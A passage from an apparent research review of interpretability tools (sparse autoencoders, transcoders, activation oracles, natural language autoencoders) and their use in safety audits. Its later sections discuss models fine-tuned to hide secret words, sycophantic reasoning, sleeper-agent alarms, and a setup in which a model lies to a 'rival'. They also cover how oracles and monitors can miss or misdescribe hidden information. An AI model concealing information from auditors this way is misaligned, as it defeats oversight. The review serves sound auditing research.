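Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The Frozen Decoder has fixed random directions, and its encoder learns when to use them. The Frozen Encoder has fixed random encoder weights and learns only the decoder directions and the thresholds at which latents become active. The Soft-Frozen Decoder starts from random directions, and each can move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at least 0.8.

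They scored the SAEs on two tasks besides reconstruction and interpretability. Sparse probing picks the latent that best distinguishes examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, and trains a probe on that latent's value alone. Causal editing takes a sentence about Paris, replaces some of its latent values with values from Tokyo, and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but keeps its other attributes the same. A learned mask selects which latents to swap. The score averages how well the edit changes the target attribute and how well it preserves the others.

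The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 latents active at a time. "Matched start" means the random directions have the same covariance as real activations, and "uniform start" means all directions are equally likely.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
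| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder, uniform start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder, matched start | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Decoder, uniform start | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen Encoder, uniform start | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all three. The sparse probing score is from the Frozen Decoder with a matched start, and the causal editing score is from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. The interpretability score also appears to be from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, although the main text gives it as 0.88.

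On the causal editing task, an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it fails completely on the target attribute and succeeds completely on the others. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above that baseline and the Frozen Decoder only 0.05 to 0.06 above it, so truly random directions are a poor substitute for trained ones on this task. In the replications at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every SAE, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. Since none of them did much better than no edit at all, their similar scores don't show whether random directions work as well as trained ones.

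The result for sparse probing is more convincing. The Frozen Decoder keeps most of the trained SAE's advantage over the chance score of 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept. Choosing one of 73,728 latents takes about 16 bits, and the choice uses the labels, so the search can contribute to the score, as it did with learned masks. The trained SAE's lead over the Frozen Decoder grows from 0.03 with one latent to 0.05 with five.

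### How much the soft-frozen baseline can learn

The claim about causal editing depends on the Soft-Frozen Decoder, so it matters how random that baseline really is. A cosine of 0.8 sounds close to the start, but it allows a rotation of 37 degrees. If u is a latent's starting direction, its final direction can be

$$d = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,v$$

where v is any direction of length 1 at right angles to u. Training can choose v freely. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. A latent that starts at 0.02 from a useful feature can therefore rotate until its cosine with that feature is

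$$0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.6 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.02^2} \approx 0.62$$

That is about thirty times the typical value for a random direction, so the constraint leaves room for a lot of learning.

Korznikov and colleagues argue the opposite. They calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that an arbitrary feature lies within reach of any of the 73,728 latents, and conclude that the baseline must succeed by combining nearly fixed random directions. But they count a feature as within reach only if a latent could point exactly along it, so their calculation doesn't rule out a cosine of 0.62.

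The paper's own results suggest that the Soft-Frozen Decoder's freedom to move its directions matters. With the same uniform start, allowing the directions to move raises explained variance from 0.430 to 0.785 and causal editing from 0.562 to 0.728, but makes little difference to sparse probing with one latent (0.669 and 0.659).

The causal editing score fell only to 0.681 when the limit was tightened to a cosine of 0.95. The learned part can still have a length of 0.31 at that limit, about fifteen times the typical cosine between random directions, so this result doesn't settle the question. A more direct test would be to subtract each latent's starting direction and check whether what remains matches a direction in a fully trained SAE.

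Another problem with the interpretability result is that the score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The Soft-Frozen Decoder's encoder trains without restriction, so a latent may be interpretable because the encoder learned when to activate it. The Frozen Encoder is therefore the more relevant baseline. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE's latents averaged 0.90.

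Korznikov and colleagues themselves address another objection, that an SAE's latents might be meaningful as a group even if individual ones aren't. They reply that researchers label and steer latents one at a time, and that the baselines score within 3% to 8% of the trained SAEs when probing with five latents. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker because five latents are a very small group.

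It is also unclear whether the remaining gaps are real. Across all models and baselines, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing, and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With three seeds each, a nonsignificant gap isn't evidence that the two perform equally. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite that supplies the sparse probing test. Two of its other metrics failed, and the rest were noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed. A small gap between a trained SAE and a random baseline may therefore be due to the metric's weakness as much as the SAE's.

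### Different seeds, different latents

If an SAE recovered the model's own features, training it again from a different random start should give the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They then matched the latents one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

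In an SAE with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared. In an SAE with about 33,000 latents on Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty, an older design, were more stable than TopK SAEs.

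An unshared latent can still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, although its closest counterpart in the other SAE was almost unrelated to it. The model may contain more features than one dictionary can hold, so that each run finds a different selection, or there may be many equally good ways to divide up the same activations. Paulo and Belrose prefer the second explanation and treat an SAE as a useful decomposition rather than a list of what the model uses. Under either explanation, a latent's absence from one SAE is poor evidence that the model lacks the feature.

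Agreement between seeds is also limited evidence, because both SAEs see the same text and could find the same single-word latents in a random network. Seed comparisons also need their own baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) reports that SAEs trained with too little compute can look fully trained when judged by reconstruction, while the similarity between two SAEs' directions is within 1.5% of what random dictionaries would give.

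### From describing activations to imitating computation

A transcoder imitates an MLP's computation by predicting the MLP's output from its input through a sparse set of latents, whereas an SAE reconstructs an activation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) proposed this approach. Replacing every MLP with its transcoder gives a "replacement model" in which a researcher can trace how one latent contributes to another.

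Errors are more serious in a transcoder than in an SAE. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, points out that an SAE only has to describe what an activation contains, whereas a transcoder can predict the right output by a different method from the model's. His example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate, using two simple units per coordinate. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned those units. But when one particular input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder also learned a latent that detected this input and produced its output directly, although the layer treats that input like any other. Handling a frequent input with one latent instead of three is sparser, so the sparsity penalty led the transcoder to memorise an output that the model computes.

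Olah found that the latent disappeared when he also trained the transcoder to match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. He calls the result preliminary and expects an imperfect match in real models because superposition blurs those responses.

Ordinary transcoders can diverge only so far, because each one covers a single layer. A cross-layer transcoder removes this limit. Its latents at one layer can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so the prediction for layer ℓ is a sum over all the layers up to it:

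$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, z_k$$

Cross-layer transcoders are designed to represent a feature once when several layers build it up together. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that this design also lets a transcoder skip steps that the model performs.

The researchers built a two-layer network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) from inputs of +1 or −1. The first layer has four units:

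$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so exactly one of e and f equals 1 if a and b differ, and both are zero otherwise. The second layer computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are 1, so i is also 1.

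A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but none of its second-layer latents was ever active. It used eight first-layer latents as a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs with the answer "true" and wrote the correct values for both layers. The other four each detected a pair that didn't differ. The original network works in two steps. Its second layer needs the results of the first, and cutting the connection between them breaks the network. Someone reading the cross-layer transcoder's circuit would conclude that the network goes from the inputs to the answer in one step. Ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, recovered both steps.

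The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut because letting an active latent write to more layers adds little to the penalty, while activating new latents in later layers would add more. The penalty uses the length of all the latent's output vectors joined into one, so writing with length 1 to each of nine layers counts as √9 = 3 rather than 9.

Language models provide indirect evidence of the same effect. In cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder made nearly all of its contribution to the predicted token, while the ordinary transcoders contributed evenly across layers. Different developers trained the two tools in the Gemma comparison, so other differences in training may partly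 explain that result.

The tools can also support opposite conclusions about memorisation. When Gemma-2-2B continues the MIT software licence with "sell", the cross-layer transcoder suggests that the model is looking up memorised text. Ordinary transcoders instead show general latents for present-tense verbs combined with latents for words about selling. Weakening the verb latents changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model couldn't have memorised. This favours the ordinary transcoders' account, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the true circuit and that these transcoders may show an intermediate step that the model doesn't use.

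They propose penalising each output vector separately, so that outputs to nine layers incur nine penalties. A commenter on the study's forum version had tried this on Qwen 3 and seen little change in how the active latents were spread over the layers. Another commenter suggested running the toy network on inputs other than +1 and −1, where a lookup table and the real algorithm could give different answers.

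### Repeating an analysis with a random dictionary

A researcher can also test a specific conclusion by repeating the whole analysis with a random dictionary. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) did this in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, while studying how fine-tuning changes Qwen3-1.7B. Using 500 texts, they looked for pairs of SAE latents, one at layer 14 and one at layer 22, that tend to be active together, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. To compare two models, they divided the number of pairs found in both by the number found in either.

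As a check, the researchers replaced the SAE's encoder with 32,768 random directions and kept the number of active latents at about 50. The measure used for comparison was how much six reinforcement learning runs differed from one another.

| Comparison | Trained SAE | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between reinforcement learning runs | 0.963 | 0.880 |
| Overlap, original and supervised fine-tuned model | 0.937 | 0.840 |
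| The same, in standard deviations from the average | −15.9 | −16.4 |
| Original and reinforcement learning model, in standard deviations | −0.5 | 0.0 |

Random directions detect supervised fine-tuning as clearly as the trained SAE does, and neither detects the reinforcement learning. The finding that fine-tuning changed the activations therefore doesn't depend on what the SAE learned. Chen and colleagues used only one random dictionary, and they didn't repeat the check against reruns of the supervised fine-tuning, the comparison they used for their main result.

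Only the trained SAE's latents can be used to describe what changed. Most of the pairs that disappeared shared a single layer-22 latent, which is active on numbers, whitespace and markup. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to give less weight to boilerplate. But the causal link between the paired latents had not weakened, even though they were active together less often. When Chen and colleagues ablated the layer-14 latents in those pairs, the effect on the layer-22 latent was no weaker in the fine-tuned model than in the original.

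## Language models trained to describe activations

Researchers have to name an SAE's latents before anyone can read them. A verbaliser skips this step and describes an activation in ordinary English. It can also add more of its own to the description than any other trained tool, because it can use everything it learned as a language model, including facts, stereotypes and the ability to solve riddles.

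### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of the target model to answer questions about the target's activations. They run the target on some text and record K activations from one layer. The oracle then receives a prompt that contains the layer number, K placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. After the oracle's second layer, they add a recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

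$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The rest of the oracle runs as usual and writes an answer. The rescaling keeps the direction of v and discards its length.

Training uses about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about the target's system prompt, an instruction at the start of a conversation, such as "talk like a pirate". Others are yes-or-no questions about a text's sentiment, language or truth. In the rest, the oracle has to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations.

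Training rewards an oracle for matching a known answer, which always comes from the text or its labels. The oracle gets the same reward whether it reads off the answer the target model computed or recovers the words and works out the answer itself. In the token-prediction examples, the oracle only has to recover nearby words.

### Testing for text inversion and outside knowledge

An oracle can therefore answer correctly without reporting anything the target model worked out. It can use text inversion, or it can answer from its own knowledge and use the activation as little more than a hint about the topic. Oracles often do both, as in the earlier example of Alice's country.

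Li and colleagues, who gave that example, tested two older verbalisers. LIT is trained to answer questions from a layer's activations at every token position, while Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a copy of the model without further training. The benchmark, which earlier work had used as evidence that verbalisers succeed, asks for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, they gave the same model the input text and the question but no activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the baseline both averaged 0.64, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. On Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27.

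Equal scores don't prove that LIT works by inversion, so Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from layer-15 activations, then gave only the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama. The average score was again 0.64. The activations evidently preserve enough of the text to account for LIT's entire score, so success on this benchmark can't show that a verbaliser does more than recover the input text and answer from it.

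To separate the target's knowledge from the verbaliser's, researchers need facts that only one of them has. Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, such as a country and a favourite food, and fine-tuned models on their biographies. In one version, the attributes fit the stereotypes associated with each person's name. In another, they shuffled the attributes among the people. A third used fantasy names and attributes. The table gives accuracy on Llama, averaged over the six attributes.

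| What the target learned | What the verbaliser learned | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped facts | Nothing extra | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled facts | Nothing extra | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy facts | Nothing extra | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fantasy facts, larger set | The same facts | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Nothing extra | Fantasy facts, larger set | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Verbalisers without extra training scored highest when the right answer fit a stereotype. With the shuffled facts, their answers matched the original stereotyped attributes more often than the attributes the target had learned. Training the verbaliser on the fantasy facts raised its scores, but the scores were just as high when the target had never learned those facts.

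This is good evidence that verbalisers answer from their own knowledge, but weaker evidence that they fail to pick up the target's. In the last two rows, each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing from the list would score about 0.1 or more. Patchscopes is also scored as correct if the answer appears at any of the layers it tries. A linear probe on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, so the activations may have contained little information for a verbaliser to read. The zeros may occur because a verbaliser cannot write a made-up word it was never trained on, even when the activation encodes it.

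### Facts that only the target knows

Karvonen and colleagues' best evidence avoids both problems. They trained each oracle only on the original model's activations and then applied it to fine-tuned copies, so it could not have learned in training what the fine-tuning added. In one test, each of 20 fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2 9B had a secret word, such as "moon", that it would hint at but never say. The researchers recorded activations on prompts that didn't contain the word and asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals.

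They also recreated the test with shuffled attributes, giving the target model only "My name is" followed by a name. On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained copy to about 14% with the fully trained oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%, although oracles with less varied training did about as well. Many attribute values belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so a guess would rarely have been right.

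Since neither the text nor the oracle contains these facts, some of the information must have come from the activations. But the oracle was still wrong about four out of five secret words, and it wasn't trained to express doubt, so it usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence. The low scores on people may be partly due to the targets, which answered over 80% of open questions about those people correctly but were near chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. This suggests that fine-tuning hadn't stored the facts very robustly.

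Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that repeated sampling can help tell an oracle's right answers from its wrong ones. They asked the oracle for the secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. This filter kept 19.4% of the cases, and accuracy on those was 94.3%, compared with 46.6% without the filter. Requiring agreement filters out random errors, but it probably does less against errors caused by the oracle's own assumptions, which could produce the same wrong answer ten times.

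### Vague answers and AObench

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested the released oracles for Qwen3 models on questions further from their training. The answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when pressed for specifics the oracles made them up with confidence. On three tasks where text inversion can't help, they were at or near chance:

- Given the activations for an arithmetic problem, the oracle had to predict the answer before the model wrote it. It produced the same few numbers whatever the problem was.
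- It had to recognise reasoning in which the model had changed its answer to please the user but never mentioned the user.
- It had to say what the model was confused about in a logic puzzle with a missing piece of information.

Oracles did better at explaining why a reasoning model was about to backtrack, or abandon its current line of thought. But tests that edited the text near the activation suggested that the oracle was mostly repeating nearby keywords. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle's answers came mostly from its own knowledge. The oracle did pick up some information from the activations on tasks closer to its training, such as detecting steering before it affected the model's text.

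Bauer and colleagues dispute the result on pleasing the user. Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, which puts their accuracy at 0.50. When scored by how much more probable "Yes" is than "No", the original oracle separates the two kinds of reasoning with an AUROC of 0.83. The information was present in the oracle's output probabilities, but an auditor who read only its answers would have missed it. A bias towards "No" can't explain the arithmetic failure, because the answer there is a number.

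Their benchmark, AObench, has eleven tasks, which they chose to be hard to solve by text inversion:

| Task | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Activation sensitivity | Whether answers change when the same tokens come from different contexts |
| Hallucination | Whether the oracle invents details about the model's reasoning |
| Vagueness | Whether its description is specific enough to be wrong |
| Domain confusion | Whether it gets the subject of the problem completely wrong |
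| Missing information | Whether it notices a gap that the model has overlooked |
| Sycophancy | Whether it detects answers meant to please the user |
| Backtracking | Whether it predicts that the model will revise its reasoning |
| Exam questions | Which answer the model would give if interrupted midway |
| Number prediction | Which numbers an arithmetic problem involves |
| Secret word | Which word the model is avoiding |
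| Persona | What instructions shape the model's behaviour |

Activation sensitivity is the most direct test of whether an oracle uses more than the tokens at the recorded positions. It doesn't completely rule out text inversion, because an activation can also encode words from earlier in the context.

Bauer and colleagues then replaced the system-prompt questions in the oracle's training with questions about the target's own written reasoning. Another model split each piece of reasoning in two and asked about the second part, choosing questions whose answers wouldn't be in the first part's text but might be in its activations. They also used activations from five layers instead of one, used the target's own writing as training text, and injected the activations more strongly. Together, these changes raised the AObench score from 0.244 to 0.435, where chance is zero. The score for specific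 answers rose only from 0.076 to 0.205, so most of the vagueness remained.

More activations also helped. On backtracking, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50, and the higher score beat that of the same model reading the full text. But 50 activations carry more of the text as well as more of the model's state, so the keyword explanation still applies. A better comparison would be the same model trained on the same questions, but with the text in place of the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early on, and it performed about as well as the oracle, though they consider the result too uncertain to be strong evidence. If that result held up, an oracle could still show that a particular activation contains some information, but a monitor would learn nothing from it that it couldn't get from a model trained to read the text.

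### How a natural language autoencoder works

An oracle's training needs questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove that requirement by training two language models together. The verbaliser, a copy of the target, receives one activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it. The reconstructor, a copy of the target's layers up to the one under study, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the activation and z the description, training minimises

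$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)}\big[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation comes to the original.

This loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be English. In some early runs without a special starting point, the descriptions turned into garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. Both models are therefore first trained on summaries of the text before each activation, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote as an account of what a language model would be attending to. A penalty then limits how far the verbaliser drifts from this style. Text summaries alone let the reconstructor explain about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations,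 and the full training raises this to 60% to 80%. A useful control would be to train a reconstructor on equally long descriptions from a model that sees only the text. The difference in explained variance would measure what the activation adds.

Some evidence connects the descriptions to the target's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the descriptions of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, rebuilt an activation from both the original and the edited description, and added the difference to the model's own activation. In about half the attempts, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no such effect on this model.

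### How much of a description is made up

The descriptions also contain many false statements about the input, called confabulations. For a text about Korean history, the verbaliser may name a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often right than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

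Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, report that confabulation gets worse as reconstruction improves. They retrained autoencoders on three open models and found correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 between reconstruction quality and a confabulation index. But the index averages the share of claims that the source text doesn't support with the number of writing defects, such as unfinished or contradictory sentences. Writing defects at least roughly doubled, while the share of unsupported claims rose by no more than about 11 points. Most of the increase in the index therefore comes from writing defects, and the disagreement with the earlier study is smaller than it looks.

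Four autoencoders released by Anthropic produced descriptions in which 76% to 93% of the claims had no support in the source text. Yet a separate model that read only these descriptions answered questions about the source with 79% to 86% accuracy and picked the true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. Unsupported claims aren't always false. For example, a correct statement that the model plans to rhyme with "rabbit" would count as unsupported if the text so far didn't mention a rabbit.

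### Picking out an activation without describing it truly

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested directly whether a description distinguishes the true account of an activation from a false one. He used a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and real chatbot conversations. As a stand-in for a human monitor he used the reconstructor itself, which turns a candidate account c into a vector and scores it by its cosine similarity with the real activation:

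$$\text{score}(c; h) = \cos\big(\mathrm{AR}(c),\, h\big)$$

This favours the tool, since a human monitor can't compare anything with the activation. The verbaliser's own description served as the true account.

The true account beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Using the true account, the reconstructor picked the matching activation out of 40 in 95.0% of cases, where chance is 2.5%. Denamganaï then had another model write fluent alternatives that changed one, two or four claims and little else, such as replacing "trademark compliance" with "copyright compliance". The true account beat these alternatives only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. With one changed claim, the figure was 60.2% across 35 conversations, and its 95% interval (47.1% to 72.8%) includes chance. Using the altered accounts, the reconstructor picked the right activation almost as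 often as with the originals, in 94.9% of cases.

The reason is partly geometric. The vector that the reconstructor builds already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves it by only 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. If the angle were exactly a right angle, the new error θ would satisfy

$$\cos\theta = \cos 22^\circ \times \cos 1.6^\circ$$

which gives about 22.06 degrees. The measured increase for a false claim was also 0.06 degrees. A paraphrase that kept every claim true raised the error by 1.78 degrees, and another conversation's description raised it by 23.86. The score depends far more on the wording than on whether the wording is true.

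This failure could also occur if the two models shared a private code, so that the reconstructor relied on phrasing an outside writer wouldn't know. Denamganaï found little sign of such a code. Having another model reword a description worsened the reconstruction by a median of only 2.1% of the gap between the original description and one from a different conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also found that paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French worsened reconstruction only slightly.

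The win rate is harder to interpret because it depends on the verbaliser's description being true. Lek and colleagues found that the source supported only about 7% of the claims in descriptions from what is probably the same autoencoder. If a claim was false before it was altered, both versions are false and no judge could pick the right one. Suppose the reconstructor always scored a true claim above a false one and ranked two false ones at random. If a fifth of the altered claims had originally been true, the win rate would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, almost exactly the observed rate. Restricting the test to claims that the conversation confirms would settle whether false claims explain the result. The geometric result doesn't have this weakness, since it measures how little any one-word change affects the score.

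Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective makes such a failure likely. A description might link an activation to apologetic vocabulary such as "sorry" and also explain it as the model's choice to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first part to find the right region of activation space. An auditor wants to know the second part, but training rewards it only if it moves the rebuilt vector closer to the original. A false account of the state's purpose would get the same reward if it moved the vector equally close.

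A false detail can improve reconstruction. For example, wrongly naming a particular Korean chronicle may point the reconstructor towards Korean court history more precisely than a cautious description would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so truth and reward are related on average. But deleting a false claim related to the text also hurt more than deleting an unrelated one, which Šekrst and Geld take as a sign that closeness to the topic is what matters. The deleted claims were all about the input text, not the model's own processing, where a false claim would be hardest to catch.

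Editing "rabbit" to "mouse" is a stronger test, because the result depends on the target model's behavior, not the reconstructor's score. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show the word points to a state that affects the output, but add that they do not establish whether the state plays the role described.

### Rewarding more than the average

Lek and colleagues identify a separate weakness in the objective and propose a change. Activations and reconstructions both have length 1 in their setup, so the squared error between an activation H and a guess u is 2 − 2H·u. If μ is the average of all activations that could have produced the description z, the lowest expected error is

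$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H - u\rVert^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert$$

The reward therefore depends only on the average. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, as all four directions do. The best expected error is 2 with or without the description, so including it does not increase the verbaliser's reward.

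Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to identify the original as "right". The reward for that word, summed over all noise levels, is about one bit. The table compares the two methods, in percent.

| Target model | Training | Questions about the source | Predicting how the model responds (F1) | Unsupported or contradicted claims |
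|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7 | 74.9 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 72.9 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 84.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5 | 73.6 | 81.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 69.6 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions are about as useful as the standard ones and contain fewer unsupported claims, though well over half of their claims are still unsupported. The argument about averages doesn't explain the improvement, because it concerns true information that goes unrewarded. Confabulation is false information that training doesn't penalize, and Flow-NLA still rewards whatever wording helps to predict the activation. Lek and colleagues also note that other differences between the runs limit how much of the change they can attribute to the new objective.

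### When an oracle can't see one concept

An oracle can also omit information that is present in the activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on a suspicious model's own activations made it worse at reading that model. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and trained a separate oracle on each copy. The oracles had the same training questions and differed only in which model's activations they received.

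The effect was clearest for models that gave hints and were fine-tuned only on the secret-word game. An oracle trained on the original model named the exact hidden word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret, and only 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. When close associates of the word also counted as correct, the rates were 99%, 86% and 51%. For models that refused to discuss the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

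The 94% should be interpreted with caution, because some of the activations came from responses in which the model was giving a clue, which an oracle could recover by text inversion and then solve. That doesn't explain the gap, since all the oracles read activations from the same models and had the same clues.

The word was also still present inside the failing oracles. A linear probe on their layer-33 activations identified which of the five words the model was hiding far more often than chance, but the oracles' own output layer ranked that word poorly. Bersia and Gaintseva found that removing the oracle's trained changes from layers 18 to 23 restored more of the word's probability than removing them from any other range of layers. The problem therefore seems to arise between the oracle's internal representation and its answer.

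The oracle's training data may explain this gap. A model that is hiding the word "leaf" may carry a trace of it in nearly every activation, whatever the text is about. The oracle's training questions are about other things, so the trace is almost never the answer, and ignoring it would improve the oracle's answers. An autoencoder could have a similar gap, because its reconstructor can learn a component that every activation shares and add it even when the description doesn't mention it. In one audit, however, an autoencoder built from the suspect model did name the model's hidden trait.

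Bersia and Gaintseva also trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". The oracle trained on the leaf model gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the oracle trained on the moon model did the reverse. Between them, the oracles could recover both words from the same activations, so an oracle's failure to report a concept isn't evidence that the model lacks it. An auditor can check for this particular failure by asking an oracle trained only on the original model the same question.

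## What trained readouts have shown in safety audits

Safety auditors try to find out things that a model's own text may not reveal, such as whether the model is lying, has a hidden goal or believes that someone is testing it. They can use a trained readout as a detector, which only has to stay accurate on new cases. If they use it as an explanation, it has to describe the model, so it should also correctly predict what the model would do if something were different.

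Many of the problems with trained tools matter less for a detector. It can combine features itself, recover the input text or use a direction the model ignores, as the sleeper-agent alarm may do. It is still useful if it keeps working in deployment and either outperforms a monitor that reads the text or costs less to run. But an explanation produced in any of these ways doesn't describe the model's own computation.

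Most of the studies below report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case, such as a lie, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means the detector ranks almost every pair the wrong way round, so its scores still separate positive cases from negative ones, but in reverse order.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor will raise. Suppose one in every 1,000 of an agent's steps is malicious, and a monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 steps, the monitor raises 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about 8% of its alarms are real.

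### When truth and the expected answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a truth probe can score below chance on a deceptive model because of the labels used to train the probe. An auditor who sees such a score might instead conclude that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. In the experiment, the system prompt states a secret bit, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

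| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

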